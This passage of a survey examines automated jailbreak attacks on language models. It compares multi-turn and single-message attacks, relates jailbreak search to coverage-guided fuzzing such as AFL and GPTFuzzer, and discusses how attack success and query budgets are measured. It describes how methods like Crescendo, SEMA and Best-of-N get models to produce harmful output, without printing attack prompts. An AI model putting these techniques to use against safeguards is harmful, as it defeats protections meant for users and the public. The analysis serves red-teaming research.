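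Novikova and colleagues suggest that a provider could remove part of the attacker's advantage by keeping its own record of refused exchanges, so that going back to an earlier turn would no longer erase a refusal.

### Twelve queries, three ways

Long conversations use up queries that an attacker could spend on fresh attempts. Suppose an attacker has 12 queries and three possible plans, with these hypothetical success rates:

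| Plan | Success rate per conversation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation of 12 turns | 45% | 45% |
| Three conversations of 4 turns | 25% | $1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$ |
| Twelve single messages | 3% | $1 - 0.97^{12} \approx 31\%$ |

The longest conversation is the most likely to succeed on its own, but three shorter ones together are more likely to succeed. A small change in success rates could change this ranking. If single messages succeeded 7% of the time instead of 3%, twelve of them would do as well as the three conversations.

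The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but some requests are much harder than others. If the target always complied with a quarter of the requests and never with the rest, three conversations would succeed no more often than one, and the 12-turn plan would be best. Zhou and Arel's results show a milder version of this effect. Crescendo, another attack that follows a single conversation, succeeded against GPT-4 31.7% of the time. Ten independent attempts at that rate would succeed on 98% of requests, but ten actual attempts succeeded on 70.9%.

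### Do conversations beat repeated tries?

Studies that compare a whole conversation with a single message cannot show whether planning is worthwhile. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with one, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and feedback. If an attacker instead sent five independent single messages, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. Even if the true rate for separate messages is somewhat lower, the comparison doesn't show that a five-turn conversation beats five separate tries.

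Yang, Lee and colleagues raised this objection in *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025). Novikova and colleagues summarize it as the claim that repeated sampling may explain much of the success of multi-turn attacks. They reply that R3 beat other conversational attacks with the same limit on queries per run. On three of six HarmBench targets, one run of R3 also succeeded more often than five runs of any of those other attacks. Versions of R3 with the same limit on retries differed by 15 points depending on what the attacker remembered.

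This is good evidence that R3 does more than draw random samples. But all the attacks it was compared with also used conversations, so the results do not show that a conversation works better than the same number of separate single messages. An attacker can also use its past failures while sending only single messages, as PAIR does.

In one experiment, allowing a longer conversation made little difference to the attacker's success. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) trained a small model to talk an AI assistant into misusing its tools, such as by revealing private data. Software, rather than a judge reading the text, checked whether the assistant had carried out the forbidden action. The attacker's peak success rate during training was 73.1% with one message and 77.4% with up to three turns. Both versions settled on similar short messages that carried out most of the attack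 at once, although the researchers had expected elaborate persuasion.

This comparison covers one training run for each kind of attacker, a limit of three turns, and one target, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The single-message attacker also worked on some other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash (56%), but almost never on GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku. Longer conversations might have helped against those two, but this was not tested.

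*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger advantage for conversations. The benchmark's 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns succeeded more often than single messages with the same harmful goals, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts raised success by up to 44.8%.

Several features of the study may exaggerate this advantage. The researchers kept scripts that had already worked on a set of models, and a different program wrote the single messages. A category's single-message score can also be low partly by chance, in which case any second measurement would tend to be higher. The judges also disagreed widely. On a small DeepSeek model, one judge put the scripts' success rate at 83.3% and another put it at 26.6%. A six-turn script also uses six queries rather than the one needed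 for a single message.

### Does the attacker need to react?

An attacker can also plan a conversation without responding to it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, train a model to write the whole sequence of messages before the conversation begins. The two kinds of plan are

$$\text{reply-dependent: } m_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid y, m_{<t}, r_{<t}) \qquad\quad \text{fixed: } (m_1,\dots,m_T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid y)$$

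where $y$ is the harmful request, $m_t$ the message at turn $t$, and $r_{<t}$ the earlier replies. Fixing the sequence makes the search much smaller. With ten possible messages and ten possible replies at each of five turns, there are 10 billion possible conversations but only 100,000 message sequences.

When the plan is fixed, the target's safe answers also can't draw the attacker into a harmless discussion, a problem called intent drift. During training, a practice target answers each sequence, and the reward depends on whether the final answer still serves the original request and on how harmful and detailed it is. When the reward didn't consider whether the answer served the original request, average success across three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%.

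SEMA's average success rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, was 80.1% with one attempt per request, compared with 46.2% for the best competing method. These averages put reply-dependent attacks at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran most of them against GPT-4.1 mini and then replayed the resulting messages on the other targets. The comparison is fairer on GPT-4.1 mini itself, where SEMA succeeded on HarmBench 79.8% of the time and the best reply-dependent attack 47.8%. But SEMA had learned from many practice conversations, while the reply-dependent attacks relied on general-purpose models and templates.

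In principle, the best reply-dependent plan is at least as good as the best fixed plan, because an attacker can ignore the replies. SEMA shows that good reply-dependent plans are hard to find, and that a well-trained fixed plan can beat existing reply-dependent ones. Feng and colleagues list more efficient reply-dependent attackers as future work.

Raising SEMA's turn limit helped up to seven turns, but a limit of ten made it worse. Feng and colleagues suspect that the attacker model in this experiment, at 3 billion parameters, was too small to write good ten-turn sequences.

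### How much of the conversation does the attack need?

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took completed attacks, removed messages from the beginning and replayed the rest in a new conversation. The target wrote new replies. They define the effective horizon at turn $j$ as the smallest number of recent messages that recovers the attack's score:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min\{k : \tilde{v}_{j,k} \ge v_j - \epsilon\}$$

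Here $v_j$ is the original score, $\tilde{v}_{j,k}$ is the score after replaying only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. For successful attacks of three or more turns, the effective horizon was about 50–60% of the original length. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough 54% of the time for one attack method and 64% for another. Luck may shorten the measured horizon somewhat, since an attack can be replayed at several lengths and the shortest successful replay counts.

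The attacker may still have needed the removed turns for its search. It might need the reply to its second message to think of its fourth, even if the fourth would have worked without the second. Wei and colleagues make this point themselves. A short effective horizon therefore does not show that the attacker could have found the short version directly.

Unneeded history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. In another experiment, failed attacks got five more turns. For one attack method, continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six targets. Going back to the highest-scoring turn raised it by 10.5 points, and keeping only the messages needed to recover that turn's score raised it by 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the shortened history raised the success rate from 13.8% to 33.9%. Finding that history requires extra replays,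 so the three approaches may not have used the same number of queries.

The effective horizon also helps with credit assignment. When Wei and colleagues reduced the reward for messages before this horizon, the trained attacker's success rate within three attempts rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

### What would reconcile these results?

Differences between targets probably explain part of the disagreement. In HarmBench tests by He and colleagues, the best single-message attack succeeded 71% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 47% on Llama 3.1 8B. It beat MUSE and the other conversational attacks that did not use reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, no single-message attack exceeded 4%, while the conversational attack ActorAttack reached 41%. A conversation may add much more against targets that reliably refuse single messages than against those where one well-chosen message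 is enough.

An attack's success rate also depends on how researchers run it. When Feng and colleagues tested ActorAttack on the same model and benchmark with the same type of judge, it succeeded only 14% of the time. This may be because they had built its conversations against GPT-4.1 mini, so its messages could not depend on gpt-oss-20b's replies.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the difference between finding an attack and repeating it. Conversation can help an attacker find an attack even if only the last few messages are needed to repeat it. SEMA moves most of that search into training, and Nellessen and Kachman's attacker had many practice conversations before it settled on a short message. Neither result shows that an attacker could succeed against an unfamiliar target without feedback.

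It is still unclear how much planning adds when attacks use the same number of queries. According to *MT-JailBench*, a conversational attack's higher success rate may come from better messages, better control or simply a larger search budget. A direct test would keep the attacker model, requests, target, judge and number of queries the same while comparing single messages without memory, single messages with memory, fixed conversations, and conversations that adapt to the target's replies and can backtrack. Comparing the first two would show the effect of memory, and comparing the last two would show the effect of adapting to replies. Comparing single messages with conversations would show the effect of planning. None of these studies ran the full comparison, and Novikova and colleagues leave even the test against repeated single messages to future work.

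## How is a jailbreak agent like a coverage-guided fuzzer, and where does the likeness end?

A bandit can only choose among tactics already written, while an agent can also make new ones by altering old tactics and keeping the changes that help. Software testers have long searched for bugs this way, a method called fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars et al., 2024) reports that Google continuously fuzzes more than 1,200 open-source projects.

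### How AFL works

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) popularized coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the fuzzer learns from which parts of the program's code each input runs. Its successor, AFL++, still publishes the original design notes, *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz*, which describe a repeating cycle:

1. **Selection.** AFL keeps a queue of inputs called seeds. The tester supplies the first ones, such as a few small image files for an image viewer, and AFL takes one from the queue.
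2. **Mutation.** It alters the seed by flipping bits, changing numbers, deleting pieces or splicing in parts of another seed.
3. **Execution.** It runs the program on the result. Beforehand, AFL has added a few instructions at each branch point, and these record every jump from one block of code to another. Adding such instructions is called instrumentation.
4. **Retention.** If the input caused a jump that no earlier input had caused, AFL adds it to the queue. It saves crashing inputs separately and discards the rest.

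Recording jumps gives more detail than recording blocks. The paths A→B→C→D→E and A→B→D→C→E run the same five blocks, but AFL counts them as different. It also keeps a rough count of repetitions, so running a loop twice instead of once counts as new, while running it 48 times instead of 47 does not.

New seeds join the queue without replacing old ones. Some earlier fuzzers kept a single input and evolved it to cover as much code as possible. In the tests the notes describe, that approach did little better than blind fuzzing, which ignores coverage.

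The queue usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 seeds, so AFL fuzzes some seeds more than others. It picks a favored group, a fifth to a tenth the size of the queue, that covers every jump seen so far with small, fast inputs. While any favored seeds have not yet been fuzzed, AFL skips 99% of the others. Once it has fuzzed all the favored seeds, it skips 95% of the other seeds it has already fuzzed and 75% of those it has not.

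One comparison used a program that applies edits to text files. The first seed, a dummy file, caused 163 different jumps. Blind fuzzing raised the total to 265. With a comparable number of runs, fuzzing guided by new blocks reached 1,130, and AFL's full method reached 2,597.

### Why coverage rewards partial progress

Suppose a program reads four bytes and contains this bug:

```
if byte 1 is "B":
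    if byte 2 is "U":
        if byte 3 is "G":
            if byte 4 is "!":
                crash
```

Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random needs about 4.3 billion tries on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer can start from a seed with every byte wrong and change one random byte to a random value each time. Each mutation has a $1/4 \times 1/256$, or 1 in 1,024, chance of getting the first byte right. The program then runs its second comparison for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps the input even though nothing crashes. Getting the second byte right takes another 1,024 mutations of that input on average. The whole search takes about 4,096 mutations if the fuzzer always works on its newest seed, but $1{,}024 \times (1+2+3+4) = 10{,}240$ if it divides its effort equally among all the seeds in the queue.

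Now suppose the program compares all four bytes in a single step. It crashes on the same input, but every wrong input runs the same code, so coverage no longer helps and the fuzzer has to guess. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) lists several fuzzers that tackle such conditions, for example by measuring how close an input came to satisfying them. An attacker faces the same difficulty as with this second program when a language model gives the same refusal to every failed attack.

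### GPTFuzzer borrows the loop

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied AFL's design to jailbreaks. It mutates templates, which are texts with a blank for the harmful request.

| Part | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| First seeds | Valid input files | 77 templates written by people |
| Mutation | Flips bits, changes numbers, splices files | ChatGPT rewrites, lengthens or shortens a template, or combines two |
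| Execution | Runs the program | Sends the completed template to the target |
| Failure detector | The program crashes | A small language model judges that the reply is harmful |
| Seed selection | Favored seeds first | A tree-search rule based on UCB, the bandit rule that favors high or uncertain payoffs |
| What joins the queue | Inputs that reach new code | Templates that succeed |

The last row shows a large difference. AFL would keep the first input with one correct byte, even though it caused no crash. GPTFuzzer uses AFL's loop without a coverage signal, so it discards every template that fails, however close it came to succeeding.

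One experiment used 46 harmful requests for which none of the 77 human-written templates had worked on a small Llama 2 chat model. GPTFuzzer could make up to 500 queries per request. Only a successful template could join the queue, and the first success ended the search for that request, so the queue never grew. Every template GPTFuzzer tried was therefore one mutation away from a human-written one. It still succeeded on 43 of the 46 requests, with an average of 178 queries. A search can do well without any signal of partial progress if a success lies one step from its starting point.

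In another experiment, GPTFuzzer tried each new template on 100 requests and added it to the queue if it worked on at least one. A template that worked only on an easy request could then lead to one that worked on harder requests. After 50,000 queries, the best template succeeded on 60% of the requests, compared with 20% for the best human-written one. Testing on many requests thus provided some of the partial feedback that a single request could not. AFL's rule would have been stricter, keeping a template only if it succeeded on a request where every earlier template had failed.

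Yu and colleagues repeated this experiment with different rules for choosing the next seed:

| Selection rule | Success of the best template | Success of the best five together |
|---|---|---|
| Each seed in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% |
| GPTFuzzer's tree search | 60% | 87% |

UCB tended to keep mutating the descendants of a few early successes. The tree search counteracts this by reducing the reward for long lines of descent and sometimes going back to an older template. Its lead over UCB is small, though, and could be due to chance.

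GPTFuzzer's success depended heavily on its initial seeds. When it started with the five best human-written templates, it succeeded on all 46 difficult requests, averaging 22 queries. When it started with the 47 templates that had never worked on the target model, it succeeded on 21 of the requests, averaging 359 queries. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the templates it generates often resemble the seeds and that it struggles to find new patterns of attack.

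More recent fuzzers need fewer queries. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate open model to estimate what the target is likely to refuse, and reaches a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than earlier methods.

### Could neuron coverage supply the missing signal?

A useful signal would pick out the failed inputs that are worth mutating further. For a failed input $x$, this means

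$$P(\text{a mutation of } x \text{ succeeds} \mid x \text{ scores high}) > P(\text{a mutation of } x \text{ succeeds} \mid x \text{ scores low})$$

Coverage meets this condition in the four-byte program, because only an input with the first byte right can lead to one with the first two right.

Code coverage itself doesn't work for neural networks, which run nearly the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that a few inputs were enough to run all of the code of the networks it tested while activating less than 34% of their neurons. It counts neurons instead. For a set of tests $T$, neuron coverage is

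$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{\big|\{n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\}\big|}{|N|}$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons, $a_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ is a threshold. The threshold is a weak point. A program either takes a branch or doesn't, but a neuron's output varies continuously, so the tester has to decide what counts as active.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested five kinds of coverage on four models in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. Their thresholds for neuron coverage ranged from 0.1 to 50, depending on the model. They started with 1,500 ordinary questions. Adding 500 paraphrases of those questions raised neuron coverage in the models' attention layers by an average of 3.2%, while adding 500 jailbreak attempts raised it by 15.2%.

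So neuron coverage can distinguish jailbreak attempts from paraphrases of ordinary questions, but this does not show that it can identify which failed attempts are promising. The largest increase, 24%, was on Pythia, which had no safety training and so no trained refusals for an attack to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacks' unusual wording may explain such increases. Their detector, trained on the number of active neurons, separated ordinary questions from attacks with about 94% average accuracy. An attacker who searched for high coverage might therefore find inputs that such a detector easily catches.

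They came closer to testing the condition above in a small experiment on Llama 2. GPT-4 rewrote five jailbreaks over five rounds. In one version, the next seed was the rewrite that added the most coverage, and in the other it was a random rewrite. Each version produced 250 rewrites.

| Round | Successes with coverage guidance | Successes with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 |
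| 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 |

Coverage guidance did better whether or not these counts are cumulative, which is unclear. But some of the difference can't come from the guidance, because the counts were already 6 and 2 in the first round, when both versions were rewriting the original seeds and coverage had not yet selected anything. The experiment also did not compare coverage with selection by success, which is GPTFuzzer's method. Zhou and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary exploration.

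The most relevant control is in *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which measured the coverage of error-causing inputs and merely noisy ones on several older language models, including BERT and GPT-2. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, and Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the extra coverage comes from the inputs being new. Using coverage to guide a search produced only slightly more adversarial inputs (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage did better as a measure of variety, and tracked the number of categories in a test set in 30 of 33 configurations. These were ordinary language tasks rather than jailbreaks, but the results suggest that neuron coverage mostly detects novelty.

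Earlier work on other neural networks reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that high-coverage tests probably found faults because they also searched directly for adversarial examples, and that coverage contributed little. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that test sets with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

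Some newer measures also lack basic properties that AFL relies on. Adding a test to a set should never lower the set's coverage, and the order of the tests should not matter. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that Neural Coverage, a leading measure based on how neurons vary together, lacks both properties. A fuzzer that used Neural Coverage could keep or discard the same input depending on when the input arrived.

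### Archives and graded scores

Another substitute for code coverage is a map of behaviors. In *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), Samvelyan and colleagues keep an archive of prompts in a grid, with categories of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model mutates a prompt from the archive to fit a chosen cell. A judge compares the replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply is stored in the cell. The archive can therefore retain a prompt that has not fully succeeded, as AFL's queue does, and a strong prompt in one cell cannot displace a weaker one in another.

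This design counters a tendency seen in bandit-guided attacks to succeed repeatedly on similar requests. It is less clear that filling one cell helps predict failures in others. The method assumes that a prompt from one cell is a good starting point for another, which may hold for closely related styles and fail for distant ones. People also choose the categories in advance, so the grid has no empty cell for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. AFL's map, by contrast, comes from the program itself, and a tester can see which branches no input has reached.

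Graded judge scores are the simplest substitute, and the evidence on them is the most direct. GPTFuzzer sorted replies into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then reduced the four categories to success or failure. A partial refusal might have marked a template worth mutating again. But Novikova and colleagues' tests of R3 suggest that graded scores mainly help an attacker get past flat refusals, and are a poor guide to which of the remaining attempts is closest to success.

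A judge can only grade differences that appear in the reply, so its score doesn't help the search if the target always returns a stock refusal. Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *NeuronFuzz* and replace the judge during the search with a continuous score computed from the target's internal activations. Their method had success rates of 76% to 100% on five open models, up to 48 percentage points above earlier methods. Unlike coverage, which rewards anything new, this score measures progress toward a known goal. It also requires full access to the model. The method uses gradients to decide what to change, so the score may not account for all of the improvement.

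### Crashes, randomness and repairs

Even with a good signal, a jailbreak fuzzer would differ from AFL in how it recognizes a failure. A crash is unambiguous, although testers need extra checks to catch bugs that corrupt memory without causing one. A jailbreak fuzzer relies on a judge that can misclassify replies. GPTFuzzer's judge, which was good by the standards of 2023, caught 94.1% of the replies that people had labeled harmful and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the others.

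Even that error rate causes trouble in a long search where successes are rare. If a fuzzer collected 50,000 replies and 1% of them were harmful, the judge would correctly flag about 471 and wrongly flag about 1,341, so nearly three-quarters of the reported successes would be false. GPTFuzzer would add the templates that produced these false successes to its queue and mutate them further, whereas AFL's queue does not fill with false crashes in this way.

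Programs are also mostly deterministic. Schloegel and colleagues point out that a program's behavior can depend on the clock or on other software running at the same time, but an input that crashes a program will usually crash it again. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same template may succeed once and then fail. If 1,000 templates each succeed 1% of the time, trying each of them once will add about ten to the queue, and those ten will be no better than the rest. Repeating each try would reveal this, but it would take more queries. When Yu and colleagues tested the human-written templates, they avoided the problem by making the target's output deterministic, but an attacker can't always do this with a commercial product.

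The third difference is that fixing a weakness in a language model can change how it handles unrelated requests. A programmer might fix a crash by adding an input-length check, which stops every input that is too long and doesn't affect inputs that never reach that part of the program. Retraining a language model changes weights that it uses for every request, so it may stop one attack while making the model more likely to refuse harmless questions or more vulnerable to a different attack. A tester therefore has to rerun the old attacks, along with tests of ordinary use.

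Retraining may also fix less than the developer hopes. Yu and colleagues describe a template that worked on one version of ChatGPT and failed on the next until they added text at the beginning. In research on image classifiers, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that retraining on failures from gradient-based searches did not repair failures that coverage-driven searches had found. A filter that blocks a specific template is closer to a local patch, but an attacker can reword the template, and a broader filter may block legitimate requests.

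### What fuzzing researchers learned about their own experiments

Fuzzing research also offers lessons about comparing search methods. Klees and colleagues found problems with the experiments in all 32 fuzzing papers they examined. To see whether the problems mattered, they used more than 50,000 processor hours to compare AFL with AFLFast, a modified version that its designers had reported to be better. The first three rows of the table come from a single target program, nm.

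| Choice | What Klees and colleagues found | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | One run of AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast about 800, but the medians of 30 runs were about 400 and 1,250 | Many runs of each fuzzer, and a statistical test |
| Running time | AFLFast led by 4 crashing inputs to 0 after 6 hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24 hours | At least 24 hours, with results plotted over time |
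| Seeds | AFLFast led by 1,239 to 448 when both started from an empty file, but only by 24 to 23 from a small valid file | Several kinds of seed, including an empty one |
| Baseline and targets | AFLFast was generally better on three programs, but had no significant advantage on two that process images and video | A relevant baseline fuzzer and a varied set of programs |

Klees and colleagues also warn against using the number of crashing inputs as the main measure. On another program, AFL and AFLFast together reported 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique by AFL's own rule. The researchers ran each input on 812 later versions of the program to see which change stopped the crash, and traced nearly all the crashes to nine bug fixes. AFLFast found far more "unique" crashes than AFL, but only slightly more bugs per run. The researchers recommend counting actual bugs and using code coverage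 only as a secondary measure, because the link between coverage and bugs may be weak.

Fuzzing researchers were slow to take this advice. Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. Very few runs can make a test useless. If two identical fuzzers are run three times each, there are 20 equally likely ways to rank their results, and in two of them one fuzzer wins every comparison. Even this most extreme result would happen by chance 10% of the time, which is too often for the usual 5% standard.

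The same problems can affect comparisons of jailbreak agents. Yu and colleagues report one figure for each of GPTFuzzer's selection rules and don't report how much the results vary between runs. The initial seeds also affected results enough that starting two agents from different templates could hide a real difference between them or create a false one. Another useful baseline would be a fuzzer that mutates only the original templates. Comparing it with the full agent at the same number of queries would show how much the growing queue contributes.

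Distinct weaknesses are harder to count in a language model than in a program. Klees and colleagues could group crashes by the change to the program that stopped them, but retraining a model may stop many unrelated attacks at once, so attacks that stop working together didn't necessarily exploit the same weakness. A jailbreak fuzzer that reports 500 successful templates may have found many weaknesses or 500 versions of one. Repeating the search can help a tester find more weaknesses. In Klees and colleagues' experiment, every run found the same three common bugs, but no single run found all nine.

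## How should an attacker's success and effort be measured?

Papers usually summarize a search by its attack success rate (ASR). ASR is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had at each request, and it doesn't measure how much effort those tries took.

### Success within k tries

If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

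$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 63%. For the same attack, a paper that allows one try would therefore report an ASR of 1%, while a paper that allows 100 would report 63%.

This calculation treats every request as equally hard. Suppose instead that half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of tries. The average chance per try is still 1%, but 100 tries succeed on only $0.5\times(1-0.98^{100})$, or about 43%, of the requests. The table adds two other distributions of success rates with the same average.

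| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half the requests, zero on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Spread smoothly, with most requests near zero (a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution) | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

An attack that succeeds on an average of 1% of tries can therefore succeed on anywhere from 1% to 63% of requests after 100 tries at each. The share is highest when all requests are equally hard, because the attacker wastes no tries on impossible requests.

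A model that refuses a harmful request once can still comply if the request is repeated. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models. The model complied with none of the requests when it answered each one once, but when it answered each one 100 times, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of them. An informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. An attack that makes 100 tries should therefore beat 100 plain repetitions of the request, which is much harder than beating one.

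### Can a tester predict a hundred tries from ten?

A tester who has made 100 tries at each request can estimate the ASR for any smaller number without assuming anything about how difficulty varies. If a request succeeded $c$ times in $n$ independent tries, the chance that $k$ of those tries, picked at random, include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the average over all requests estimates the ASR for $k$ tries. Two successes in 100, for example, give 19% for ten tries. Predicting a larger number of tries is harder. In the table, a uniform 1% chance and the half-impossible case differ by only half a percentage point after ten tries, which is one request in a test set of 200. After 1,000 tries they differ by a factor of two.

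Interest in such predictions grew out of Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that sends a request many times with small random changes until one version works. According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the attack's success rate seemed to follow a power law in the number of tries. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a tester could fit a line to the results from a few tries and extend it to predict the success rate for many more.

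*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) starts from the differences between requests. It assumes that each request's chance of success comes from a Beta distribution, with two parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the tester estimates from a modest number of tries. The predicted ASR after $N$ tries is then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

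where $B$ is the beta function. For large $N$, the share of requests that are still unbroken shrinks in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve that share. A smaller $\alpha$ means that more requests are nearly impossible, so progress is slower.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) had to change this method to fit its own results. Many requests never succeeded in 100 tries, and a Beta distribution can't give a group of requests a success chance of exactly zero, so the study added a separate share of requests that can never succeed. A single Beta distribution also fitted badly because some requests succeeded on nearly every try while many others rarely did.

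*Escaping Alignment* finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and it models the differences between requests with a log-normal distribution instead. It also questions a later report that progress speeds up after very many tries, and suggests that small datasets could produce this effect. In a small dataset, the last unbroken requests may be one or two of moderate difficulty, so the end of the curve reflects their particular chances of success rather than a general law.

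We often can't tell from the data whether a request is impossible for the attacker or just very hard. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, there is a 90% chance that 100 tries all fail, but a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds. A forecast for 1,000 tries therefore depends on an assumption about how many requests are impossible, which can hardly be checked with 100 tries.

All these methods also assume that attempts do not build on one another. An agent that learns from replies may do better late in its search than early. In Jain, Hartmann and Li's contests between models, almost every success came after the first round. The tester therefore has to run the search for the full budget when the agent learns from replies.

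### Five conversational attacks under the same rules

Zhang and colleagues measured how much reported results depend on the budget and the judge. Their framework, MT-JailBench, splits the search loop into five interchangeable components: strategy, prompt generation, evaluation, flow control, and refinement, which rewrites failed messages. The strategy can be fixed or newly generated, and the prompt generator can write all its messages in advance or one at a time in response to the target.

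The researchers rebuilt five published attacks in this form: Crescendo, Chain of Attack (CoA), ActorBreaker, Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) and XTeaming. They first ran each attack with its designers' settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they ran all five with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn, and no restarts. They also rescored the attacks with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three judges agreed. The judges from CoA and FITD gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the third used a five-point scale. The table shows the results for GPT-5.

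| Attack on GPT-5 | Original budget, own judge | Equal limits, own judge | Original budget, three judges agree | Equal limits, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rose from last place to second once the attacks had the same limits and judges, while FITD fell from second to last. FITD's success hardly depended on its larger budget, but most of its successes failed the requirement that all three judges agree, which cut its ASR on GPT-4o from 86.8% to 17.6%. CoA's ASR fell sharply under both the shared limits and the three-judge rule. On the other three targets (GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models), Crescendo came first and XTeaming second.

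The equal limits still put some attacks at a disadvantage, because the ban on restarts removes part of how those attacks work. XTeaming can restart with a new strategy, and ActorBreaker can switch to a different line of conversation. Limiting only the number of queries would have isolated the effect of budget better, since an attacker with ten queries could still use some of them to restart.

The three-judge rule may also understate how well attacks that came with a lenient judge can do. Such an attack can stop as soon as its own judge counts a reply as a success, even if a few more messages would have produced one that the other judges also counted. Nguyen and colleagues note that stopping rules of this kind change which replies a target produces. FITD might therefore have scored higher than 17.6% with a stricter judge.

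Differences of a few percentage points mean little here, because each of the 159 requests accounts for 0.6 points. Crescendo's ASR on GPT-4o rose from 74.2% to 79.3% when its budget shrank, even though a larger budget shouldn't lower an attacker's success, since extra queries can be left unused. The difference is only eight requests, and could be due to chance or some other difference between the two configurations.

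To find out which components matter, Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks. They tried different prompt generators first, then refinement methods, then flow control, keeping the best version at each step. Prompt generation made the largest difference, and Crescendo's own generator was the best. Refinement and flow control had more moderate effects. Crescendo and XTeaming both write each message in response to the conversation so far, which may explain why they did better than attacks that write their messages in advance. This procedure tests only some combinations, so a component that did badly with Crescendo's other parts might do well with different ones.

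The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies. They compared XTeaming's generator, which used a new strategy for each run, with Crescendo's, which kept one strategy but chose its words more randomly. Crescendo's generator reached a high ASR within a few runs and XTeaming's caught up more slowly, so random variation within one good strategy was about as useful as a prepared list.

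Finally, the researchers combined Crescendo's prompt generator with XTeaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX. It had a higher ASR than both of its sources on 19 of 21 targets, and it beat Crescendo by more than 20 percentage points on several. This is good evidence that what the component tests found is useful beyond the four original targets. But the researchers scored this comparison with the five-point judge alone, without the agreement rule that had changed the earlier ranking. Crescendo and XTeaming both use a five-point judge during their own searches, so some of CrescendoX's advantage could come from better exploiting that judge's errors.

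### How judges err

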